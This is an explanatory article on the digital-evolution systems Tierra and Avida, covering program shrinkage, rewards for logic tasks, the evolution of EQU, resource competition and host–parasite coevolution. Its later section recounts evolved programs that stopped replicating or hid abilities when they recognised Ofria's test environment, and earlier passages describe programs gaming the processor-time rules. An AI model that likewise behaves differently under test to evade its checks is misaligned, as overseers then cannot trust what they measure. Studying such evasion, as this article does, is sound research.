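Ray also measured how much evolution could improve copying when the slicer favoured short programs. He ran Tierra for 500 million steps at each of eight mutation rates. At the two highest rates, copying mutations affected every program or every second program in each generation, and the community often died out. Programs shrank fastest when one in four had a mutation, and more slowly at each lower rate. But the greatest variety of program lengths coexisted at one in eight or one in sixteen.

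The shortest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions. It needed 146 steps for its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839, which makes it 5.75 times as efficient. Most of the gain came from having 3.6 times fewer instructions to copy, and the rest from using about 1.6 times fewer steps on each one. At the size-neutral setting, only the saving in steps per instruction would have given it an advantage.

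Ray's published listings show why the ancestor takes more steps than the 22-instruction program to copy each instruction. In every round except the last, the ancestor's copying loop skips the jump that leads out of the loop but still runs through the four do-nothing symbols of the template after that jump. This wastes four of its ten steps per copied instruction. The 22-instruction program stores the address of its own beginning before it starts copying, and leaves the loop by returning to that address. This needs no template, so each round takes six steps.

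The short program also has an order of operations that a human programmer would be unlikely to choose. Its divide instruction comes near the beginning, before the program has measured itself or requested any memory. The instruction fails the first time it runs because there is no offspring to split off. When the program returns to its beginning after copying, the same instruction releases the finished offspring.

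In runs that had the same mutation rate and differed only in their random numbers, the programs stopped shrinking at different lengths. In some runs they got down to 22 instructions, while in others they stayed at 27 or 30 however long Ray let the run continue. He concluded that evolution could settle on a good design from which it could not easily reach the best one.

How much programs shrank also depended on their instruction set. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) compared Tierra's original instruction set with three new ones, each with its own version of the ancestor. With the original set, the best run reduced the program to 30 per cent of its starting length, and the average was 35 per cent. With a second set, designed by Kurt Thearling, the best result was 57 per cent and the average 60 per cent, and programs took longer to reach those lengths. Programs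 became shorter with both sets, which supports the idea that the slicer set the direction of change.

### Claiming memory to get processor time

The cleverest copying code that Ray describes came from a run of 15 billion steps. This run used the size-neutral rule, so a program's turn was equal to the size of its block of memory. But the slicer counted all the memory that a program had reserved, whether or not it contained any code.

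One program from the end of this run had 36 instructions and had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor jumps back to the start of its loop after every instruction it copies, but the evolved program copies three before jumping back, so it does fewer checks and jumps. It takes 18 steps to copy three instructions, or six steps each.

The program could have copied each instruction in five steps instead of six, but it used the extra steps for a second trick, which doubled its normal share of processor time. After calculating its length as 36, it doubled the number and requested 72 cells of memory for its offspring. The offspring used only half of the block, but the slicer gave it turns of 72 steps. Because the doubled number also served as the counter for copying, the program had to lower the counter by two for every instruction it copied, which added three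 steps per round. Adjusted for its doubled share of processor time, it used the equivalent of three steps per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

Ray had removed the advantage of being short, but programs then evolved to gain processor time by appearing longer than they were. He wrote more generally that evolution will explore an operating system's rules and find ways to get more of the resources they control. The gain in this case was only relative, because if every program in the soup doubles its memory, none gets more time than its neighbours. Half of the occupied memory is then empty.

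Rules about death can create similar openings. Ray mentions a system by a researcher named Skipper that had an instruction that killed any program that ran it. The best strategy was to carry the instruction without running it and get other programs to run it.

A program's processor time also depended on how many processors it could have. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, Thearling and Ray (1994) let one program run on several virtual processors at once and found that selection led to more and more parallel copying. The ancestor program used two processors, each copying half of the program, and its descendants evolved to use as many as the system allowed. Each extra processor brought extra time, so the growth stopped only at the limit the experimenters had set.

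### Network Tierra: programs that could look for idle machines

Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that the original Tierra, after a long period of rich evolution, "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He built Network Tierra to find out whether a larger and more varied environment would lead to more complex programs.

Ray took the Cambrian explosion as his model, the rapid appearance of many kinds of large animals more than 500 million years ago. Those animals were complex because their cells had specialised into different types, such as nerve cells and blood cells. In Network Tierra, a cell is a virtual processor. As *Digital-Organic Analogies* explains, all the cells of an organism share one copy of its program, just as the cells of an animal carry the same genes. Cells belong to different types if they run different parts of the program. Ray measured success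 by the number of cell types. He started with two and hoped that evolution would produce more.

The programs lived on a network of ordinary computers, where Tierra ran in the background at low priority and paused whenever someone was using the machine. The available processor time therefore varied between machines and over the day. Programs could collect data about the other machines and send their offspring to one of them. Ray described this in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* as foraging for processor time.

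*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes the first organism, which had two reproductive cells and eight sensory cells. Each reproductive cell copied half of the program. Meanwhile, each sensory cell collected data on a different machine, including its speed and how many cells were already running there. The sensory cells then compared their results in pairs, narrowing the eight machines to four, then two, then one. When the offspring was ready, the parent sent it to that machine and erased the local copy.

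According to *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a New York Times report on a network of 150 computers, Ray said that the organisms had lost their sensory cells in every test run of the previous year and become simpler. Then Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, found errors in the sensory system's code. A new test began on 3 November, and Ray's team reported that complexity started to increase immediately.

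The loss of the sensory cells makes sense because an organism has to copy its sensory code every time it reproduces. If the code gives no useful information about where to send the offspring, a mutant without it copies itself in fewer steps and loses nothing. The early tests could not show whether sensing was worthwhile, because the organisms' senses did not work properly.

Ray found that the sensory cells had later split into two groups, each carrying out a separate part of the original sensory task, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. He took this as the first sign that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase in complexity he was looking for. The change barely met his criterion, and he noted that two cells can run different code for trivial reasons. Deciding whether a difference mattered took a lot of analysis by hand. Going from two types to three is also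 far from an explosion of new forms, and the sensing itself came from Ray's design.

The organisms tended to go to machines that were idle at night, where more processor time was available. One would expect this from the rules, because an organism that can identify an idle machine and send its offspring there will have more descendants than one that sends them to a busy machine. Ray gave the organisms the ability to sense and move, and selection could then act on how they used it.

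### Did Tierra run out of novelty?

Ray originally defined life as anything that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, by which he meant evolution that keeps producing structures nobody designed. In his first papers, he claimed that evolution in Tierra was open-ended. Critics accepted that the parasites and their successors were new, but doubted that Tierra would keep producing such novelties.

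Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a way to test this in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They recorded how long each new type in a system persisted and added up the totals over time. Because some types persist by luck, the researchers compared the results with a version of the same system in which survival was random. Adaptive activity measured this way kept growing in the fossil record but not in Echo, a model of interacting agents by the computer scientist John Holland. Echo differs from Tierra in many ways, so this is only indirect evidence about Tierra.

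Russell Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of Tierra programs. Length is a poor guide to complexity because long programs may contain code that does nothing, so his measure discounted instructions that could change without affecting the program's behavior. In the size-neutral run he reported, programs became longer but not more complex. Other runs might differ, but this result is a reason for caution about treating Ray's jumps to 400 and 800 instructions as gains in complexity. Similarly, a run of 2.56 billion steps produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, but a program can have a new length without being able to do anything new.

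One reply is that complexity should be judged across the whole community of programs rather than in individual ones. Much of what evolved in Tierra was a response to other programs, and Ray argued that this process could sustain itself, since each new strategy changes the environment for all the others. He later said one could argue that Tierra's communities grew more complex, at least until they reached stasis. Some individual programs became more complex too, and the unrolled loop is a good example. But evolution in the original Tierra stopped, which suggests that adaptation to other programs is not enough to keep it going.

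Ray also replied that Tierra had been far too small and its runs far too short. The original soup had little room for complex individuals. But he was certain that greater scale alone would not have ended the original experiment's stasis, so Network Tierra also had an environment that varied from place to place and from hour to hour.

By the late 1990s, Ray and his critics agreed that the original Tierra had stopped producing much that was new, but they did not agree on why. Ray suggested that computers might be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry and might never support anything as rich. He also wrote that the programs in such experiments had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that there was no evidence yet on how far digital evolution could go.

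He had meanwhile suggested another change to the rule for sharing processor time. Experimenters could insert useful code into digital organisms and reward them with processor time according to how well and efficiently that code worked. An organism's share would then depend on the work it did for someone else, as in Avida, and no longer only on its length.

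## Avida: processor time paid for computing tasks

Chris Adami, who came to the California Institute of Technology in 1992, first tried rewarding programs with processor time in Tierra. He wanted them to evolve solutions to small mathematical problems without his prescribing a method. Ofria and Wilke describe his approach in *Avida*. To evolve programs that could add, he monitored the numbers each program read and wrote, and gave it extra processor time whenever an output was the sum of two inputs. If the bonus was larger than the time the addition took, the program could use the rest to copy itself. Some simple tasks evolved, but Tierra had many limitations as a laboratory, and in the summer of 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to build a new system.

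O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes Adami as calling these rewards the most important difference between Avida and Tierra. But the team also changed where programs live and how they die.

### Private memory on a crowded grid

Each program in Avida has its own memory and virtual processor. In the usual set-up, no program can read, run or overwrite another's code, so a program that loses its copying instructions cannot run a neighbour's the way Tierra's parasites did. Experimenters can allow other kinds of contact, and parasites have evolved in Avida under those settings. The processor resembles Tierra's, but it also has an input and an output through which a program exchanges numbers with its environment.

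The world has a fixed number of cells, and each cell holds at most one program. The cells usually form a grid in which each has eight neighbours. When a program divides, Avida puts the offspring in a nearby cell and deletes whatever program was there. This replaces Tierra's reaper, and in the default set-up it is the only way a program can die. Errors do not bring a program closer to deletion.

Experimenters choose the rule that decides which neighbour an offspring replaces. If the choice is random, about half of all programs die before producing any offspring. If the offspring replaces the oldest program nearby, evolution runs faster because nearly every program gets a chance to reproduce. The oldest program is the parent itself about 40 per cent of the time. Experimenters can also remove the grid and let offspring land anywhere, so a successful type can spread faster.

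### How merit turns into copies

A program's merit is a number that determines how fast its processor runs compared with the others. A program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Avida measures time in updates, and the average program executes 30 instructions per update. This average stays the same whatever the programs' merits are, so one program can speed up only if others slow down.

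In the best-known Avida experiment, which Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami published in 2003, merit was the program's length multiplied by a reward for each task it performed:

merit = *L* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

*L* is the length in instructions, and each *r* is the reward for one task. A program that performs no tasks has a merit of *L*. Including the length makes the rule size-neutral, like Tierra's slicer at a power of 1. If a program needs *s* steps to copy itself, its rate of reproduction is proportional to its merit divided by *s*:

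rate of reproduction ∝ (*L*/*s*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

A program can therefore gain by copying itself more efficiently, which raises *L*/*s*, or by doing more of the tasks that the experimenter rewards with processor time.

The ancestor in that experiment had 50 instructions and needed 189 steps per copy, which takes 6.3 updates at average speed. Suppose a mutant performs the simplest task, which has a reward of 2, using 10 extra steps. Its merit is 100, compared with the ancestor's 50, so in a world full of ancestors it executes about 60 steps per update. It needs 199 steps per copy, which takes 3.3 updates, so it makes 1.9 copies for every one that an ancestor makes. If both types keep doubling at these rates and offspring can land anywhere, the descendants of one mutant among 3,600 programs will be in the majority after about 13 ancestral generations, unless they die out early by chance.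 They need longer on a grid.

Once every program performs the task, the advantage disappears because all merits are equal again. Each program executes 30 steps per update, and a copy takes 6.6 updates, slightly longer than it took the ancestor. All 3,600 programs now perform the task, and the experimenter gives out no more processor time than before.

Avida recalculates a program's merit only when the program divides, so performing a task brings no extra processor time until then. The new merit applies to both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this design. If programs started slow and had to earn their speed, some might never execute enough instructions to reach the tasks. If the extra time came immediately, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take all the processor time, and the population would stop reproducing.

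### Nine operations and their rewards

The tasks are logic operations on 32-bit numbers that Avida supplies. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), compares two numbers and gives a 1 wherever their bits are the same and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, the four-bit numbers 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program earns the reward only if all 32 bits of its output are correct, but Avida does not check how the program computed them.

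Only one of the 26 instructions in Avida's language, nand, is a logic operation. It gives a 0 where both bits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build every other logic operation by combining nands. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) set the reward for each operation at 2 raised to the smallest number of nands it requires.

| Operation | Gives a 1 where | Nands needed | Reward (merit multiplied by) |
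|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input bit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the two bits are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both bits are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first bit is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one bit is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | neither bit is 1 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one bit is 1 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the two bits are the same | 5 | 32 |

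Each operation counts only once in a program's lifetime, so repeating an easy one adds no merit. A program that performs all nine operations multiplies its merit by 2^25, or about 33.6 million.

### The evolution of EQU

Richard Lenski, who runs long evolution experiments with bacteria, and his colleagues wanted to know how a complex ability can evolve when no single change could produce it. EQU suited this question because the shortest program they could write for it, which could not copy itself, had 19 instructions.

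Their ancestor could copy itself but perform no logic operations. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying, and the other 35 were repeats of one instruction that did nothing. No single mutation could give it even the simplest operation. Each copied instruction had a 1 in 400 chance of changing into another, one birth in 20 added an instruction, and one in 20 deleted one. The ancestor's offspring therefore averaged 0.225 mutations each. Every population started as 3,600 identical ancestors on a grid and ran for 100,000 updates, enough time for 15,873 ancestral generations.

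The team ran 50 populations with all nine rewards in place and, as a control, another 50 with a reward only for EQU. They also ran ten populations for each of the 36 ways to remove the reward for one or two of the eight simpler operations.

| Rewarded operations | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
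| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reduced reward schemes, so no single simpler operation or pair of them was indispensable. Chance could explain the difference between 46 and 34 per cent, but almost certainly not the complete failure of the control.

The control populations failed to evolve EQU even though they tested more genotypes than the fully rewarded populations, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. They tested more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. But without a reward for simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces of code from which EQU could be built. The control shows that EQU is much less likely to evolve without those rewards, but it does not show that this is impossible, because a success rate of a few per cent could easily produce no successes in 50 populations.

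The first programs to perform EQU built heavily on simpler operations that had evolved earlier. Their parents already performed between four and eight of these operations, with a median of seven. In 19 of the 23 populations, a single mutation then completed EQU. Lenski and colleagues disabled each new program's instructions one at a time and found that a median of 28 instructions were needed for EQU. In one population they studied closely, EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler operations.

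### Steps that were harmful when they appeared

Discover (2005) quotes Lenski as saying that Avida gave him more information in an hour than years of work on bacteria had. Avida can record every mutation in every program, so in the population they studied closely, he and his colleagues could trace the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end of the run. Along that line, there were 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent, and EQU appeared at the 111th.

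Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half. The mildly harmful ones may have survived only because a helpful mutation soon followed in the same program. One of the two severe ones disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the line repaired the damage.

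The other came at step 110 and destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND. Only two programs ever had this genotype. At step 111, one of their offspring gained EQU and lost AND. If we count only the rewards, merit halved at step 110 and then rose eightfold at step 111, because the program gained a factor of 32 for EQU and lost a factor of 4 for AND.

To test whether the harmful mutation at step 110 had just happened to occur before a very good one, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary for the gain.

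They repeated this test in the other populations. In five of the 23, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A temporary loss was therefore useful in some populations but not generally required. The test covered only the last mutation before EQU, so it could have missed earlier harmful mutations that also mattered.

Such a step can succeed only if the weakened program reproduces before its neighbours replace it. This is possible in Avida because a program with half the merit of its neighbours still gets some processor time. A rule that removed every program as soon as it did worse than its parent would have blocked these three routes to EQU.

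### How much depended on the rewards

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler operations on which EQU could build. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features arise from simpler ones that were themselves useful. The biologist Francisco Ayala doubted such work more broadly, telling O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in."

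The rewards determined which abilities could spread. Of the 23 mutations that produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded, because they also damaged something else. In Tierra, which did not reward logic, a program that spent time on EQU would have had fewer descendants than one that didn't. But the rewards did not determine how programs performed EQU. According to Ofria and Wilke, all 23 populations evolved different code for it. The number of steps in the line of descent before it appeared ranged from 51 to 721.

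The rewards were also extremely large. With a reward of 32, EQU would have been worth performing even if it had made copying 30 times slower. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, a critical study, notes that helpful mutations of this size are very rare in nature. It found that fitness rose by a factor of about 20 million in 10,000 generations under Avida's default settings. When the study used smaller effects, chance largely decided the fate of mutations that changed fitness by 20 per cent or less, and selection had no visible influence on those below roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent.

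Those thresholds vary with population size and mutation rate, which affect how small a difference selection can act on. But the criticism does limit what we can conclude from the 2003 result, which shows that a series of large rewards can lead programs to a difficult task, but not how well a series of small ones would work.

### Rewards that run out

In the 2003 experiment, an operation earned the same reward no matter how many programs performed it, unlike in most markets, where a service earns less when more suppliers offer it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested what happens in Avida when the rewards can be used up (*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, 2004).

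Suppose two tasks each have a fund of 600 units of reward per update. If 500 programs perform the first task and 100 the second, a program earns 1.2 units from the first or 6 from the second, so the second type multiplies faster. If both tasks take the same processor time, its advantage lasts until there are 300 programs of each type and they all earn 2 units. After that, whichever type becomes rarer earns more and recovers. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, and it can keep several types in a population indefinitely. With fixed rewards, being rare brings no advantage, and the type that copies itself faster takes over.

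Chow and colleagues gave each of the nine logic operations its own resource. Performing an operation used up some of the matching resource, leaving less for other programs. All nine resources flowed in at the same rate, and 1 per cent of each drained away at each update. Each population had 3,000 programs and no grid, and newborns replaced programs at random. The ancestor could copy itself using a basic allowance of processor time, but it performed none of the logic operations.

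Chow's doctoral thesis, *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (2005), reports that every program had exactly 100 instructions and that a copy contained an average of 0.5 mutations. The inflow of each resource ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, and most runs lasted 400,000 updates. An unused resource builds up to 100 times its inflow per update, at which point the drain equals the inflow. That level is 10 units for the whole population at the lowest inflow and 10 million units, or more than 3,000 per program, at the highest.

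The team ran 25 populations at each rate and counted species, which they defined as clusters of closely related programs. They found the most species at intermediate rates and far fewer at both extremes. The thesis also reports how many pairs of species had evolved together in the same population. There were 4 such pairs at the lowest inflow, 111 at an inflow of 10, 90 at 100, 97 at 1,000 and 4 at the highest inflow.

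When resources were very scarce, performing an operation took more processor time than it gained, so the dominant programs continued to rely on the basic allowance. When resources were very plentiful, the simplest operations gained enough processor time for every program, and the single type that copied itself fastest took over without performing the more demanding operations. At intermediate rates of supply, a mutant could benefit from using any resource that few other programs were using.

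The supply of rewards also affected how much of the available work populations did. They used few of the nine resources at very low inflows, all or nearly all at intermediate inflows, and a number in between when supply was unlimited. The unlimited result seems to conflict with the 2003 experiment, in which unlimited rewards produced programs that performed all nine operations. The results probably differ because harder operations earned much larger rewards in 2003, whereas Chow and colleagues gave the same reward per unit of every resource.

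No population ended with more than six species. In one population with six, at an inflow of 1,000, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species. One species used only one resource, while another used five. When the researchers turned off mutation and removed any one of the six, that species could re-enter the community from small numbers, and the population returned to a stable balance. The combinations of operations differed from run to run and followed no obvious rule.

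The counts depend partly on how the researchers defined a species. They calibrated their method on populations with unlimited resources, which in theory should support only one species, and set it so that 75 per cent of those populations counted as one. The other quarter counted as more than one, so an average slightly above one is not evidence of lasting diversity. The experiments with removed species also support the peak at intermediate inflows, because they show directly that the types could coexist.

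Chow also started populations with programs that already used all nine resources, and one of these populations split into six species too, so the ancestor's lack of skills did not cause the diversity either. Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier set of 30 Avida populations that produced even more varied communities. Some ended with nine specialists, one for each resource, and others with a couple of generalists that divided the resources between them.

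### Programs that stopped copying under test

Programs can also gain processor time by producing correct outputs in ways the experimenter did not intend. Avida originally gave programs 16-bit numbers, and Ofria and Wilke report that programs soon evolved to guess at random, which often took less time than doing the computation. The team switched to 32-bit numbers, which makes a correct random guess 65,536 times less likely. Ofria and Wilke warn that other kinds of cheating are harder to find, and advise researchers to step through the code of some evolved programs to see how they work.

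Ofria's attempt to stop programs from benefiting from rewards failed in a more elaborate way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story, which is a recollection and not a controlled study. The organisers asked researchers on mailing lists for anecdotes about surprising results, received 90 and published 32. The contributors, including Ofria, became co-authors, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. The account does not report how many runs Ofria made, how often the behaviour evolved or what the code looked like.

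Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. Under those conditions, a program can do well because it performs tasks and so copies itself faster, or because mutations do less damage to it. He wanted to study the second effect alone, so he tried to keep copying speed from improving.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, it returned the mutant to the population. This was a reasonable way to screen mutations in Avida. Lenski told O'Neill that his team had used a similar method, testing every new mutation and then allowing or blocking it according to its effect on fitness.

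At first, copying speeds stayed constant, as Ofria expected, but then they began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they appeared not to copy themselves. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

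Programs could evolve to pass the test without recognizing it as a test. The filter deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents, so one that stopped copying on the test inputs would pass. If those inputs rarely appeared in the main population, stopping on them would barely slow the program's copying there. Later mutations that made the program faster in the population would also pass, because the program would still stop during the test. Lehman and colleagues do not give the order in which the mutations occurred, but this is one order the rules allowed. The filter made halting on the test inputs an advantage, because lineages that did it could keep improvements that other lineages lost.

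*Testing Darwin* (2005), a news digest, gives a slightly different earlier account, reporting that Ofria's programs were "playing dead" and did not process numbers when he tested them. Hiding their ability to perform tasks would also have been enough to pass. The two accounts agree that the programs behaved differently under test, but leave it unclear exactly what the programs stopped doing.

Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as in the main population, so that programs could no longer recognise the test by its numbers. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a program that performs a task half the time, which has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test without performing it. About half of such programs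 would then copy themselves faster in the main population. Programs may have used the random inputs to vary their behaviour, for instance by performing a task only when one number was larger than another.

The odds favoured such programs because the system tested a program only when a new mutation occurred. If a mutant passed, the system did not test its exact copies. Suppose a task doubles a program's speed, and a mutant performs it in half of its lifetimes. The mutant has an even chance of deletion at the start, but if it survives, its descendants run at about one and a half times the old speed on average. The same mutation can also occur in other programs, and only one of the mutants has to pass.

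A more realistic test could not solve this problem, because a program's success depends on what its whole lineage does over many generations, and a single short trial measures only what the program does once. Ofria and Wilke note that Avida's test environments also did not reproduce the main population's levels of limited resources or the presence of other programs, and that the tests had to stop running a slow program after some time and treat it as dead. They nevertheless found that the tests worked well in most circumstances.

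Ofria finally solved the problem without a separate test, by tracking how fast programs actually copied themselves along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Because the system now measured a program's speed where it actually reproduced, a program could no longer gain by behaving differently under test. Ofria could do this because he had access to the ancestry and copying speed of every program in the population and could delete any of them.

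## Avida: parasites that take their hosts' processor time

Under Avida's usual rules, no program can run another's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise. Luis Zaman, Suhas Devangam and Charles Ofria therefore wrote a parasite themselves, along with a rule for when it can enter a host, and used it in 2011 to study how parasites affect the variety of hosts. A larger team ran experiments in 2014 on how complex the hosts become.

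### The infection rule

An Avida parasite runs inside its host as a second thread, a separate sequence of instructions that shares the host's processor. It copies its own code but gets all of its processor time from the host. When a copy is complete, the parasite runs an inject instruction instead of dividing as an ordinary program would. Avida then picks a random cell in the world and tries to insert the new parasite into the program there.

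The attempt succeeds if the host and parasite perform at least one of the same logic tasks. A host that performs only AND can be infected by a parasite that performs NOT and AND, but not by one that performs NOT and OR. The two programs don't need to use the same code for the shared task. An attempt also fails if the cell is empty or the host already has a parasite.

A host can't protect itself by giving up tasks altogether, because it has to take up some of the environment's single resource before it can reproduce. It can do so by performing any of the nine logic tasks, and a hard task brings in no more than an easy one. Whichever task a host performs, some possible parasite can exploit it. Zaman and colleagues compare this to the bacterium *E. coli*, which needs surface receptors to take in food, and the virus lambda, which infects it by attaching to such receptors.

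The experimenters also set the parasite's virulence, which is the probability that it gets any given cycle (one step of processor time) that would have gone to its host. At a virulence of 1, the host gets nothing and the parasite is in effect a predator. The numbers of hosts and parasites then rise and fall in turn, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations. At 0.5, host and parasite share the processor time equally, and both populations settle at steady numbers. The main experiments used 0.8, at which an infected host takes about five times as long to copy itself.

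Tierra's parasites ran on their own processors and hurt their hosts only by crowding them. They also arose by mutation, whereas *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into pathogens, or pathogens into free-living programs.

Zaman and colleagues gave hosts no instructions for creating threads, since a host might otherwise have resisted parasites by running more threads of its own. They also set Avida to clear the infection whenever a host divided, so parasites never passed from parent to offspring and gained nothing from their host's reproduction.

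### More kinds of host

The 2011 experiment had 50 runs with parasites and 50 without, each lasting 200,000 updates in a world of 14,400 cells that were not arranged in a grid. Every run started with a host of 320 instructions that performed only NOT. In the runs with parasites, the researchers waited 3,000 updates and then exposed 400 cells to a parasite of 80 instructions that also performed only NOT. To escape, a host had to lose NOT and gain another task, and the parasites then had to gain that task too.

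Zaman and colleagues measured diversity with the Shannon index, a standard measure in ecology:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the fraction of hosts that perform the *i*th of 512 possible combinations of tasks. *H* is 0 if all hosts perform the same combination, and ln *n* if *n* combinations are equally common. Parasites raised *H* by 1.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.51 to 2.06), which is equivalent to having about six times as many equally common combinations.

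Parasites might increase host diversity by keeping existing kinds of host from dying out, or by helping new ones to get established. To separate the two effects, the researchers switched off mutation halfway through and let the communities settle for another 100,000 updates. Hosts with parasites were still more diverse, by 1.15, or about a factor of three. The researchers then restarted from the same halfway points with mutation left on. This added 0.65 more diversity to communities with parasites than to those without, so parasites seem to have done both. The comparisons leave out nine of the 50 communities with parasites, because the parasites died out in at least one version of the run.

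The likely reason is that parasites put common organisms at a disadvantage, much as limited resources did in the experiments by Chow and colleagues. When most hosts perform NOT, parasites that perform NOT multiply, and hosts with a rarer task do better until they become common in turn. In 2011 Zaman and colleagues had not yet ruled out another explanation, that resistant hosts compete less well and prosper only while parasites are numerous.

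Avida's matching rule provides a reason why a parasite would hold back the most common hosts in particular, which Ray's single comparison in Tierra did not explain. The effect also persisted across dozens of runs.

### Harder tasks for the same reward

In the 2003 experiment, EQU evolved only when simpler tasks earned extra processor time. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed those graded rewards in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) to test whether parasites could push hosts towards complex tasks instead. They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without for 500,000 updates, or nearly 8,000 generations of the ancestral host. They scored each host by the fewest nand operations needed for its hardest task, from 1 for NOT to 5 for EQU.

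EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others. In 2003, it evolved in 23 of 50 populations that were given rewards. We can't tell from these figures whether parasites or rewards work better, because the 2014 populations were larger and had five times as long to evolve.

Complexity rose a little even without parasites. The ancestor already performed one of the two simplest tasks, and a mutant that performed no task could not reproduce, so complexity could drift up but not down.

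Parasites raised the complexity of hosts, but hosts could in principle have kept escaping them by switching back and forth between NOT and NAND forever. NAND is exactly as simple as NOT, and it was nearly always the first new task to evolve, so the first escape added almost no complexity. Harder tasks don't give better protection in themselves, because a parasite that performs EQU can infect any host that performs EQU. Having to abandon NOT therefore doesn't fully explain the rise in complexity, even though most other tasks are harder.

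The parasites kept their old tasks and often came to perform four or five each, while most hosts performed only one. An extra task lets a parasite infect more hosts, but it exposes a host to more parasites. Several kinds of host coexisted, so parasites that could infect many of them did well. A host that went back to NOT would therefore meet parasites that still performed it. Zaman and colleagues call this retention of old tasks the parasite population's "memory". The tasks that few parasites performed were increasingly the hard ones, since the easy ones had evolved early and parasites already performed them.

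A task that slows a host's copying can still help the host if it keeps parasites out. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all hosts that perform NOT carry a parasite, and that infected hosts reproduce at a fifth of normal speed. NOT hosts then reproduce at 60 per cent of normal speed on average. Now suppose that hosts performing EQU instead of NOT take 30 per cent longer to copy themselves, but no parasite can perform EQU. These hosts reproduce at 77 per cent of normal speed and outcompete the NOT hosts. Once parasites evolve EQU too, EQU hosts lose this protection but still take longer to copy themselves, for the same resource.

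To check this explanation, the researchers counted, for each task, how many of the parasites in their runs could not infect a host that performed only that task. As the runs went on, the tasks that kept out the most parasites were increasingly the complex ones. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 populations, nearly always after the hosts had evolved XOR or EQU.

Another set of runs began with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU. With parasites present, the hosts at first became simpler very quickly, because they could escape the parasites by switching to simple tasks. As they ran out of simple tasks that let them escape, their average complexity levelled off at a higher value than in runs without parasites. This suggests that parasites gave an advantage to hosts that performed any task the parasites could not yet match, whether hard or easy.

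### Parasites that could not respond

Hosts might have evolved the same way against any varied set of parasites, even one that never changed. Zaman and colleagues tested this and related possibilities with several more treatments.

| Treatment | What the parasites did | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| No parasites | – | Lowest |
| Coevolution | Evolved along with the hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Evolved with the hosts until the researchers removed them at 250,000 updates | In between |
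| Frozen | Kept the mix of genotypes from the midpoint of a coevolution run | In between |
| Replayed | Changed as they had in an earlier run, regardless of the current hosts | In between |
| Challenge | One parasite genotype at a time faced one host genotype | About the same as with no parasites |

In the frozen treatment, Avida gave each newborn parasite a genotype drawn at random from the saved list instead of its parent's code, so a parasite that infected many hosts did not make its own type more common. The replayed treatment worked the same way, except that the list changed every 1,000 updates to follow the earlier run, so the parasites changed over time but not in response to the hosts they were infecting.

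Hosts in both the frozen and replayed treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, though the evidence is weaker for the replayed treatment. Both treatments produced less complex hosts than coevolution did, by more than chance would explain. The frozen result is easier to interpret because only three of the 49 frozen host populations drove their parasites extinct. In the replayed treatment, 30 populations eventually did, compared with 12 under coevolution, so many of those hosts spent part of the run without parasites.

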